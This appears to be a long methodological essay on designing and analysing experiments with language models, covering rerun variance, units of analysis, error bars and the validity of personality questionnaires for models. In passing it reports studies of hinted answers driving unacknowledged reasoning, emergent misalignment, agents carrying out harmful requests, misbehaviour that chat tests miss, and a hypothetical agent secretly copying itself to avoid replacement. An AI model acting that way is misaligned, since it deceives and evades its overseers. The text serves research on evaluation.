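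The third use of branching, which moves part of a model's reasoning into a different prompt, has no real counterpart in research on people. A psychologist can ask people to think aloud, but cannot move part of that reasoning into another person. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and selected 40 questions on which the hint worked. For each, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence, then its first two sentences, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they pasted in more of the reasoning. The hint had apparently biased many small steps, so a search for one dishonest sentence would probably have missed its effect.

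### The classic threats to internal validity

Fresh runs remove several of Campbell and Stanley's threats to validity. There is no maturation between runs because the weights stay the same, but the growing context can change the model's behaviour within a long run, so researchers should compare the two conditions at the same stage. Testing effects also disappear, unless there are saved notes, altered files or contamination. Subject selection is not a concern because both conditions use the same weights.

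History, the risk that outside events during an experiment affect its results, depends on the set-up. If the model runs on the researcher's own computer and has no internet access, outside events cannot reach it. If it searches the web, a news story that breaks between the first condition and the second can change its answers. Mixing the conditions in random order spreads the effects of such events across both, as it does with people.

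Instrumentation remains a threat because another model often grades the responses. A company might update that model halfway through the study, and the new version might be stricter about what counts as a shortcut. Researchers can avoid this by saving every response and having one fixed version of the grading model grade them all at the end. The problem is harder to fix with human observers, because they cannot unlearn their experience.

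Regression to the mean affects model reruns just as it affects human-subject experiments, because it comes from how researchers choose cases. Suppose a model takes a shortcut 20% of the time in each of 200 scenarios, and a researcher runs each scenario ten times. About seven scenarios will show five or more shortcuts by chance. If the researcher picks those seven, adds a warning to the prompt and reruns them, the rate will fall from at least 50% to about 20% even if the warning does nothing. The same thing can happen when someone saves a surprising conversation and starts changing details. The first change may seem to stop the behaviour, even if the behaviour would have been absent just as often in exact reruns. Researchers can avoid both problems by making new runs of the original and changed versions and comparing only those, leaving out the results that led them to choose the case.

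Refusals and timeouts are the closest equivalent to dropout. Suppose the model reasons for longer without the deadline, and 100 of those 1,000 runs hit a time limit before it acts. If all 100 would have ended in shortcuts, the true rate is 30% in both conditions and the deadline has no effect. Sarkar ran into this problem in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), which tested whether models give the same analysis of a prompt each time. In one part of the study, 70 of 627 planned outputs were missing. These were not a random sample, because a model that fails once is more likely to fail again. In another part, one DeepSeek model produced nothing usable in 27 logged attempts. Sarkar first attributed this to the model but later suspected the time limit in the testing software. By then the service had withdrawn the model, so Sarkar could not check.

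A refusal is often a result as well. In a test of propensity, the researcher may want to count refusals of harmful requests, but in a test of capability, a refusal hides what the model can do. The safest practice is to report refusals and timeouts separately and keep every run that started in the total, much as medical researchers count patients in the group they were assigned to even if they stop taking the drug.

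### Facts the model infers from the wording

Changing one sentence in a prompt may change more than one thing about the situation the model responds to. The best evidence comes from *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023), whose pricing experiment Lin used as an example. Gui and Toubia wanted to simulate shoppers, but the problem can arise whenever a researcher varies one fact and leaves others unstated.

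In one study, researchers set each of 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price. As the price went up, GPT-4o mini gave higher guesses for past prices, rival prices and the number of days before the product expired. The simulated share of purchases rose and then fell, whereas about 1,000 Americans who answered a similar question became steadily less willing to buy.

Real shoppers may also draw conclusions from a price, but a researcher's random choice of price cannot change what they paid last month, and random assignment balances such facts between groups. A shopper simulated by a model has no past until the prompt suggests one, so changing the price in the prompt can change the shopper's past as well as the offer.

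One possible fix is to state the missing facts. Describing details such as the shopper's age and income made the simulated results more realistic but did not fully solve the problem. Stating the rival's price draws attention to something that ordinary shoppers may not think about. Gui and Toubia's own remedy, telling the model what the experiment varies, improved the results for all the models they tried. But it is a poor fit for many safety evaluations, because telling a model that the deadline is an experimental variable also reveals that it is in a test.

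The coding experiment shows that adding the sentence about the release raised the shortcut rate by about 10 points. It may not show that time pressure caused the increase, because the sentence could also suggest that the user cares more about speed than quality, or that someone else will check the code later. In Shadish and colleagues' terms, the internal validity is strong, but the construct validity of the label "time pressure" is in doubt. To support the claim about time pressure, the researcher could create it in several different ways and state in both conditions how much quality matters and who will review the code.

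### The same input can give different outputs

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where identical runs should give identical text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a large open model from Alibaba answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

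The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The number of other people using the service can therefore change a token's score very slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one the model picks, and from then on the two runs have different contexts.

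Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 responses came out identical. This made the system slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new method and 42 seconds after an improvement to one component. The improved version therefore took about 60% longer than the standard software, which seems acceptable for a research study, though perhaps not for a busy commercial service. Another team has since built the method into SGLang, a program for running models, as described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

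The differences can affect test scores as well as phrasing. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation across these combinations was about 9 percentage points for accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because their long chains of thought contain many near-ties between possible next tokens. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all the variation, but storing a model that way takes twice the memory. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and doing the arithmetic in 32.

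The problem persists at higher temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities and found that those between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 shifted much less.

These shifts are mostly harmless in the coding experiment because they add only a little random variation to both conditions, which averages out over 1,000 runs. They could bias the result if the researcher ran one condition at a busy time of day and the other at night, which is another reason to interleave runs from the two conditions. Comparing a single run per condition at temperature zero is much riskier, since the two outputs might have differed even with the same prompt. Replaying recorded noise is the most fragile design, because one changed token can change the rest of the text.

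### Hosted models and outside environments

An agent that uses tools has sources of variation beyond its sampler and arithmetic. The table is based on a list in *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026).

| Where variation enters | What can differ between runs | How a researcher can hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Which tokens the software draws | Reuse the random state with the same model, context and settings |
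| Computation | Rounding, batch size, model version | Run the model on controlled hardware, which is usually impossible with a hosted service |
| Context | Retrieved documents, stored memories, available tools | Save the full context and reuse it |
| Scaffold | Retries, time limits, rules for reading the model's output | Fix the software version and, where possible, the timing |
| Environment | Web pages, databases, files, replies from people | Use snapshots, simulated tools or recorded replies |

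Fixing the random seed helps only with the first row of the table. As Hydari and Iqbal note, this cannot prevent a web page from changing or a connection from timing out.

Recorded replies work only while the model does what it did before. If a changed prompt leads the agent to search for something new, the researcher has no recorded results to return and has to use the live web or make some up. A simulated environment can respond to any action, but the more artificial it is, the less the results may apply to real use. Some actions also have consequences that researchers can't undo between runs. For example, if an agent emails a real customer, the customer will still remember the email when the next run begins.

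When a company hosts a model, it controls most of the second row. Researchers cannot see the batch size or the rounding, and some services don't let them save the random state. The company can also withdraw the model. Sarkar tested eight open models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks, so nobody can now repeat the study as designed. Anyone with an open model's weights can still run it on their own hardware, though small differences in computation may remain. If a company withdraws a closed model, outside researchers can no longer run it under either condition.

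## Statistical studies of what counts as one subject

The coding experiment with the release deadline used 1,000 runs per condition, and its margin of error was based on counting each run as a separate case. This is correct for a claim about one model version and one programming task. But every run used the same model and the same task, so the experiment contains only one case for a claim about language models in general or programming tasks in general.

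We can learn about other people from a survey of 1,000 people because each respondent has a different history, and one person's answer reveals little about the next person's. A thousand answers from one model all come from the same weights. Lin accepts that fresh runs of one prompt can be independent draws from the range of answers the model might give, but not that they are independent participants. The closest human equivalent would be to interview one person 1,000 times, with the person forgetting each interview before the next. This would show precisely what that person tends to say, but almost nothing about anyone else.

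Pseudoreplication is the statistical mistake of counting repeated measurements of one case as separate cases. It makes the margin of error too small but leaves the average unchanged, so nothing in the result looks odd.

### Five possible units

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares a model to a participant who reads 40 sentences in a language experiment, which gives the researcher 40 reading times but only one participant. Lin distinguishes three units that are easy to confuse. The unit of observation is a single response to a single item. The experimental unit is the smallest thing that the researcher samples or manipulates independently. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. A researcher who runs each of several models 20 times and compares the averages has 20 observations per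 model, but each model is still one case.

Responses are nested within conversations, conversations within model versions, and versions within model families. Items are crossed with models because researchers usually give every model the same items.

| Unit of analysis | Claim it can support | What 1,000 answers could amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Response | How often this version gives a certain answer to this exact prompt | 1,000 cases, if each answer comes from a fresh run |
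| Conversation | How often this version does something in a conversation that starts this way | 20 cases, if each conversation has 50 responses |
| Item | How well this version would do on other items of the same kind | 100 cases, if each item gets 10 runs |
| Model version | How versions of a certain type behave | 10 cases, if 10 versions give 100 answers each |
| Model family | Whether a pattern holds across separately developed models | 3 cases, if the 10 versions come from three families |

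Responses within a conversation are not independent. A model that refuses a request early may keep refusing partly because its first refusal is still in the context. Model versions in the same family share much of their training recipe, so tests of ten versions may amount to repeated tests of one developer's choices.

### The variance of a mean score

The usual formula for an evaluation's margin of error comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which applied long-established methods from survey research to language models. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger set of questions that its designers could have asked. A model's score on a question then has two parts. One is the average it would get on that question over endless runs, which varies between items because some are harder than others. The other is chance, which varies from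 run to run within an item. For a mean score over N items with K runs each,

variance of the mean = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / N

Take an evaluation with 100 items and 10 runs of each, where every answer is right or wrong and both variances are 0.125. This would happen if the model got half of the items right about 85% of the time and the other half about 15% of the time, for an average score of 50%. The standard error is

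√((0.125 + 0.125/10) / 100) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points. Someone who wrongly treats all 1,000 answers as independent would add the two variances together and divide by 1,000, which gives √(0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points. The correct 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 57%, while the wrong one runs from about 47% to 53%.

Running the same items more times hardly reduces the standard error. As K grows, the within-item term shrinks toward zero but the between-item term stays the same, so the standard error never falls below √(0.125/100) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points. Spreading the same 1,000 answers over more items reduces it much more.

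| Items | Runs per item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.7 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.7 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |

The last row shows when 1.6 points would be the right answer, namely when the evaluation really does contain 1,000 different items.

Survey researchers often reach the same result using the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance. It equals 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between items. Here ρ is 0.125/0.25 = 0.5, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Multiplying the wrong variance of 0.00025 by 5.5 gives 0.001375, whose square root is again 0.037. The 1,000 answers therefore give the same precision as about 182 independent ones.

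### Why temperature zero does not help

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to eliminate the within-item variance, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose the items in the example are true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single token. At temperature zero the model always picks the likelier token, so it would get all the 85% items right and all the 15% items wrong. The within-item variance falls to zero, but the between-item variance doubles to 0.25. The standard error is then √(0.25/100), or 5 points, which is worse than the 3.7 points from ten ordinary runs and no better than a single ordinary run of each item.

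Changing the temperature can also change the score. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly across questions, from one third to 100%. Its average score is 67% at a temperature of 1 and 75% at zero, although the model is the same. Evaluators who want to know how the model performs in ordinary use would therefore get a precise estimate of a different quantity if they set the temperature to zero.

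When the answer is a single token, Miller recommends using the probability the model gives to the correct token. In the example, this would reach the 3.5-point floor without reruns. The method doesn't work when the model reasons before it answers, and companies that host models often don't reveal the probabilities. In those cases, the best option is to run the model at its ordinary temperature enough times to make the within-item term small.

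### Items that come in groups

Miller's formula assumes that the items are independent, but in many evaluations they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller took this grouping into account for an Anthropic model, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only about 10%. How much information an evaluation loses therefore depends on how similar a model's scores are within a group, as well as on the number of groups.

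Even weak similarity between prompts can greatly reduce the effective sample size when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per group and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts. The evaluation set in *KinyaMed* (2026) is an extreme case, with 17,942 rows made from nine sentences. A margin of error based on rows would show how much the score might change with more variations on those nine sentences. Anyone deciding whether to use the model needs to know how it would do on different sentences, and for that purpose the set has only nine cases.

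Nadaf (2026) faced a similar problem in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Training a model on a narrow set of bad advice, such as risky financial tips, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics. The study links this to a representation of the speaker's persona that the model already had before the training. One part of the study produced 5,200 graded answers from only eight prompts. Nadaf notes that counting the answers as independent would inflate the effective sample by more than two orders of magnitude. The exact factor depends on the correlation. If ρ were 0.5, as in the example above, the 5,200 answers would be worth about 16 independent ones.

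The choice of unit can also determine whether a result counts as significant. In one experiment, Nadaf prevented training from changing a part of the weights associated with the persona, and a measure of misalignment fell. The one-sided p-value was 0.033 when calculated from all 195 wordings of the prompts and 0.052 when calculated from the 75 distinct prompts, although the estimated effect was slightly larger in the second calculation. The difference between these p-values is unimportant, but a reader using the usual cut-off of 0.05 would draw opposite conclusions from them.

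Calculating the margin of error correctly does not make up for unrepresentative items. Betley and colleagues, who discovered this kind of misbehaviour, saw it in 20% of answers to eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions they had registered in advance. The formula assumes that items are drawn at random, but the eight questions were picked for their striking answers, and rerunning them any number of times would not reveal the lower rate on the larger set.

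Sometimes a published figure leaves the unit unclear. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model states that four of 328 test prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But the model answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 responses in all. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% (one harmful response for each of the four prompts) to 1.2% (all five). Predicting how many harmful replies users will receive requires the rate per response, which Anthropic could have reported without further testing.

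### A consciousness test moved from brains to a language model

Differences between items can also produce a false finding. The clearest evidence comes from van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, which examines what happens when a researcher applies a test made for brain recordings to a language model. Van Rooyen uses "consciousness" to mean only that information becomes available for report and use, and takes no position on whether models feel anything.

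The test comes from the theory that a faint stimulus enters consciousness either completely or not at all. In the human version, 20 people heard a vowel played at different volumes over background noise while electrodes recorded their brain activity. If the theory is right, responses to a barely audible vowel should fall into two groups instead of varying smoothly from weak to strong. The software fits a statistical model of each pattern to the recordings and compares how well the two models predict new data.

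In the language-model version, a text contains between zero and eight clues about a concept, such as a particular animal, and the response is a number calculated from the model's internal activity. Brain responses to the same sound vary from trial to trial, but a fixed model version responds identically to the same text, so the researcher has to create variation by changing the text. Because only one version is studied, there is also no population of participants. The concept becomes the unit, and a positive result would support a claim about how this version handles other concepts of the same kind.

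To find out how often the test would be wrong, van Rooyen simulated 12,000 datasets in which responses varied smoothly, so any finding of two states was an error. The software found two states in 989 of them when it used the statistical models from the human test. Of these errors, 651 came from the 1,000 datasets where concepts differed most in how many clues they needed. With three clues, an easy concept already gets a strong response while a hard one still gets a weak response. Combined, these responses look like two states, even though the response to each concept rises smoothly. After van Rooyen adapted the test to allow for such differences, it found two states in none of the 12,000 datasets and in 599 of 600 datasets that did contain two states.

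The 989 errors came from statistical models that ignored differences between items, not from counting the wrong unit, since both versions of the test used the concept as the unit. The errors are still relevant to the choice of unit, because those differences become central to the analysis when the unit changes from participants to concepts. The 12,000 datasets cover conditions that van Rooyen chose, and the adapted test could represent all of them, so neither count is a general error rate.

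Even with a sensible unit, the adapted test's margins of error were still unreliable. Its 95% intervals contained the target value less than 90% of the time in six of the 12 simulated conditions, and 22% of the time in the worst one. Van Rooyen is still fixing this problem and has not yet used the test to draw a conclusion about a real model.

Studies of people also have to account for differences between items. Van Rooyen cites Schütt and colleagues, who simulated experiments that sampled both participants and stimuli. Tests that accounted only for the sampling of participants produced false positives in up to 60% of cases. An evaluation of one model often samples only items, so failing to account for that sampling is an even more serious mistake.

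### Models as cases

Some questions require a sample of models. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a set of dilemmas in which both options are legitimate, and placed each model on two scales of cultural values. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same when the researchers changed the role, topic, language or temperature, even where scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. A claim that one model scores higher than another is therefore safer than a claim about either model's score.

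Twenty models is a small sample. The standard corrections for grouped data use the groups themselves to estimate how much groups differ, and they tend to underestimate this when there are few groups. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 groups. They warn that with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to give false positives 5% of the time can give them 8% to 12% of the time. These figures come from general research on grouped data and may differ for a particular evaluation. Didenko and colleagues compared the results for their own rankings with randomly reshuffled data, which is a better choice with so few models but does not make the 20 models representative of any larger group.

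Lin recommends about 20 or more models for analyses that estimate variation between models. With fewer than five, the results should count as descriptions of those models only. These numbers are too low if several of the models are copies or close relatives. For small studies, Lin advises generalising only across items, since researchers can write or collect more of those from a defined set of possible questions. This is sensible, but a study of three models and 1,000 well-chosen items can show only how those three models handle such items.

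### When one model is the whole population

A developer deciding whether to release a model could object that much of this is irrelevant. The developer's claim is about one version, which they can test as often as necessary, so there is no larger group of subjects to sample.

The objection is correct for claims about that version. Differences between models drop out of the calculation, so a sample size of one model is not a weakness. The same applies to a comparison of two named versions, which is more like comparing two particular students than two schools. Miller recommends giving both models the same items and analysing the difference item by item, because items that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. If a second model in the earlier example has the same variances, and its item averages correlate at 0.5 with those of the first, the standard error of the difference is 3.9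 points with this method and 5.2 without it. Even with this method, detecting a gap of 3 points in 80% of attempts takes about 970 independent questions if the item-by-item differences have a variance of 1/9.

However, the objection removes the uncertainty that comes from the items only if they too are the whole population of interest, as can happen when a regulator requires a model to pass one fixed exam. In that case the between-item variance doesn't matter, and the standard error in the earlier example falls to √(0.125/1,000) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 points. Treating all answers as independent gave 1.6 points, which is too large for a fixed set of items and too small for new ones. Most developers are interested in new items, since they test a few hundred harmful requests to learn how the model will respond to the millions they did not write.

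The objection fails for claims about anything beyond the tested version. A thousand runs of the current version provide no estimate of how much the next one will differ. Claims about training methods are easy to get wrong because they can look like claims about a single model. If a researcher trains a model on bad advice and its behaviour gets worse, reruns can show that this trained copy behaves worse. The researcher has to repeat the training to show that the method tends to have this effect, because a different random starting point or order of examples produces different weights. Nadaf points out that resampling prompts cannot reveal this variation, since the trained models stay the same. Some of Nadaf's comparisons had only one training run per condition, so Nadaf estimated the variation from conditions with several runs and widened the margins of error to include it. This assumes that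 training is about equally variable in every condition, which only more training runs could check.

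## Questionnaire and role studies of models without a life history

A person's score on a personality questionnaire is clearly about that person, but a language model's score on the same questionnaire could describe the weights, the assistant character that users normally meet, or a role that the prompt has just assigned. Any of these can stay the same while another changes, so researchers need to decide which one they are studying before they can say whether a score is stable.

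### What a trait score means for a person

Many of these studies use the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People rate statements about themselves, usually from 1 to 5, and their score for each trait is the average of their ratings on that trait's statements. A person who agrees with "I worry about the future" is summing up years of experience and will probably still be a worrier next month. Lin reports that people who scored higher than others on a recent Big Five questionnaire mostly did so again eight weeks later, with scores from the two sittings correlating at between 0.76 and 0.84.

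This agreement matters because of the ceiling that reliability places on a score's correlations. To see where the ceiling comes from, suppose an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and random error. Reliability, r, is the share of the variation in X that comes from real differences between people:

r = Var(T) / Var(X)

If the error is unrelated to both the true score and an outcome Y, then

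Corr(X, Y) = √r × Corr(T, Y)

Even if a trait completely determines an outcome, a measure of that trait with reliability r can have a correlation of at most √r with the outcome. This limit is 0.87 to 0.92 for reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.63 for a reliability of 0.40.

### What could have a trait in a model

A model has no continuous past to hold its answers together, but several other things could do so.

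| Possible bearer of the trait | What should stay the same | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Scores under every role and prompt | Assign many different roles |
| The trained assistant character | Scores whenever nobody assigns another role | Vary the wording, language and topic |
| An assigned role | Answers and behaviour each time the role returns | Assign the role in many fresh runs |
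| One conversation | Answers from beginning to end | Repeat questions late in the conversation |
| The model with its scaffold and memory | Behaviour across tasks as the memory grows | Test the same agent weeks apart |

Researchers have not agreed on what a questionnaire measures when a language model answers it. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) asked whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population from which each prompt draws a different individual, and they tried both interpretations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young discuss a third view, on which a model plays characters it learned from its training text. If that is right, a character's answers may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour, because the character may not know how the model would act or may lie about it.

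### Personality and moral tests of early models

The best-known finding in this area is that models agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. Because some items describe the opposite of a trait, the researchers could measure agree bias, the tendency to agree whatever the item says. It works out as

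(average answer to items for the trait) + (average answer to items against it) − 6

A strong extrovert who answers 5 and 1 scores zero, as does a strong introvert who answers 1 and 5. A respondent who answers 4 to everything scores 2. The human average was close to zero, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

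The opposing items are not strict negations of each other, so someone could reasonably agree with both, as Huang, Jiao and colleagues pointed out. But people answered the same items and showed almost no bias on average, so this objection can't explain the gap between people and the two weaker models.

In a second experiment, Sühr and colleagues treated each model as a population. They assigned it short personas, with details such as a love of hiking, and collected 100 completed questionnaires for each set-up. In human data, the answers fall into five groups that match the five traits. None of the models produced this pattern, so a hundred roles played by one model are evidently a poor substitute for a hundred people. When the researchers assigned no persona and left the first answer free, the answers varied too little to analyse, even at higher temperatures.

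The case for stable traits comes mainly from *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023, later extended). The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a 44-item Big Five questionnaire every two weeks from mid-September 2023 to late January 2024. The model version changed once during that period.

| Trait | Average over the period | Lowest and highest sitting |
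|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.12 | 4.01 to 4.23 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.12 | 4.00 to 4.28 |
| Extraversion | 3.68 | 3.60 to 3.79 |
| Agreeableness | 4.20 | 4.11 to 4.37 |
| Neuroticism | 2.28 | 2.20 to 2.36 |

Only the highest agreeableness score differed significantly from its average. Huang and colleagues also combined five sets of instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five styles of option label and two option orders to make 2,500 versions of the test. GPT-3.5's scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.4 on each trait, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people, and the researchers concluded that the model was more consistent than people.

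That comparison is unfair to people because the human figure measures how much people differ from one another, while the model's figure measures how much a single model's scores vary. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.80, one person's score would typically vary by 0.7 × √(1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.3 between sittings. By this rough estimate, GPT-3.5 was about as consistent as a person, which is still impressive for a test that included ten languages.

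When Huang and colleagues told the same model directly to be a person with a certain personality, its scores shifted in the intended direction. Asking it to play some of the 16 characters they tried did the same, although heroes scored much like the default assistant. Its scores stayed about the same when it first wrote frightening or happy stories, or when it was given a short biography. The stability over four months was therefore that of the default assistant character, and the same weights could produce other personalities at any time.

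Moral preferences were less stable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, explain how new option labels could reverse the preferences that Takemoto had reported. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. Case 1 saved more lives in about three quarters of Takemoto's dilemmas that compared larger and smaller groups, so a model that habitually chose Case 1 would seem to prefer saving more lives. When the labels were changed to "(A)" and "(B)", a small Llama 2 model chose "(B)" almost every time it gave a valid answer, so it seemed to prefer saving fewer.

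Oh and Demberg then balanced the data and asked each question in 16 forms. The Llama 2 model never gave the same answer to all 16. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in this part of the study, did so for 12.61% of the dilemmas, compared with about 0.003% expected from random guessing. Its consistency depended heavily on the subject. Across three forms of a question, its answers disagreed 16% of the time on saving people or pets, 22% on saving more or fewer lives, and 70% on saving men or women. Random guessing would give 75%. The model seems to have had a real preference for people over pets and practically none about gender, so a single score for its moral consistency would hide this difference.

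These models are now several generations old, and larger ones were already steadier in both the personality and the moral tests, but the problem with question formats has lasted. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found that moral verdicts from different structured question formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. All three formats produced the same verdict in 35.7% of model-scenario combinations.

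### Why a stable score can be empty

Retests at a temperature of zero can hide how close a model's choice was. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49%, it will agree on practically every retest, though at a temperature of 1 it would disagree almost half the time. Huang and colleagues also used a temperature of zero for their 2,500 versions, but they changed the prompt each time, which is more informative than repeating the same prompt.

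Familiar items can have a similar effect. Big Five questionnaires are common online, and a model may have learned typical answers along with the questions. Lin suggests that this could explain GPT-3.5's steadiness, and cites studies in which a model's answers lost coherence when prompts departed from familiar wording. Huang and colleagues tried to rule this out by rephrasing the items, but a paraphrase of a well-known item may still be recognisable. New questions about unfamiliar situations would be a better test.

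A model's answers can also be consistent with one another simply because the earlier ones are still in the context. Suppose the order of the options leads a model to agree that it is talkative. If the next item is about enjoying parties, the conversation already contains a talkative speaker, and the most likely continuation is that this speaker enjoys parties. Sühr and colleagues saw signs of this in Llama 2, whose answers were more strongly related to one another when its previous answers were in the context than when each item had a fresh context. Huang and colleagues presented 17 to 27 items at a time, so some of the consistency they found could have the same cause. Lin notes that the effect can weaken in long conversations, and a model may end up contradicting its early answers.

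Another problem is that the usual reliability coefficient depends on differences between subjects. Huang and colleagues showed that one model's average scores barely moved, but results from a single model cannot give a retest correlation like the human ones, because there is no variation between subjects. Calculating one requires several models, and they may be too similar. Suppose developers have trained ten assistants to be friendly, and their true agreeableness scores have a variance of only 0.010. If random error adds a variance of 0.015, each score is typically off by 0.12 points, which looks very steady. Yet the reliability is 0.010/0.025 = 0.40, and agreeableness scores could not correlate with the assistants' behaviour above 0.63.

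High reliability would not establish what the score means either. Lin compares a personality questionnaire for models to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time but is a poor measure of the water's temperature.

### Self-reports compared with behaviour

Several of the studies that Lin reviews compared models' questionnaire answers with their behavior, and the results were mixed. Li and colleagues (2024) found that a model could score low on extraversion and then respond to open-ended scenarios like an extrovert. Zou and colleagues (2025) had people work on tasks with chatbots and then rate the chatbots' personalities. The chatbots' own questionnaire scores correlated only weakly with these ratings, except for agreeableness. The users' ratings were also a better guide to how well the conversation had gone than the chatbots' scores were.

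Assigned roles can produce odd results too. Zakazov and colleagues (2024) simulated Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter orders participants to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. Models told to be highly agreeable refused much earlier than models with no assigned personality, and many stopped before the learner showed any distress. One might expect an agreeable person to obey the experimenter for longer. The role may have made the models kinder to the learner, or it may have changed how they understood the scene.

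Other methods worked better. Jiang and colleagues (2024) assigned personalities to models and had them write stories. The models' questionnaire scores matched the assigned personalities, and human readers could detect some of the traits in the stories. Ma and colleagues (2025) measured whether a model leaned towards positive or negative associations with 5,000 neutral words, instead of asking it to describe itself. The results correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text that the model wrote later. This is strong evidence about the tone of a model's writing, but the test and the outcome were closely related, since both measured sentiment in text.

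Evidence on values is less encouraging. A 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, cited in Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter, compared four leading models' stated preferences with the choices they made, and found that small changes in the prompt's format could often change the preferred option. *Position*, the latest version of Sühr, Dorner and colleagues' (2026) case for tests designed for AI, cites work by Jung and colleagues (2026) on human questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. The rankings from these questionnaires did not match rankings from practical tasks well enough to support their use on models. Comparing questionnaires with tasks is more useful than another retest because it checks whether the scores reflect behaviour.

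### From a questionnaire to an agent

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that questionnaire answers are an especially poor guide to AI agents, meaning models that work inside a scaffold. They mean safety tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. A researcher who draws conclusions about an agent from such a test has to assume that the answers carry over to the model when it has tools, and from described situations to real ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mostly dispute the first assumption.

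In one example, a questionnaire states that a model's company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent in that position would see chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files, and an email mentioning an update to a new model. Nobody would tell it that it faced a moral choice or offer it two options. To copy itself, it would have to notice the email, form a plan and run a series of commands, each of which might look harmless. It could also react to the results of each step, and its scaffold might supply notes from earlier work.

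Some of the paper's evidence shows that tools and planning software make models more capable. For instance, one scaffold raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%. Such gains are weak evidence about whether a model's values change. The studies of harmful requests are more relevant. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused such requests in conversation often carried them out as agents, without any trick to get around their training.

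The strongest evidence comes from a model already known to misbehave. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave this model standard training on human feedback, which rewards the answers that human raters prefer. It then did well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. The chat tests missed a tendency the model still had, so a disagreement about what "safe" means cannot explain the failure.

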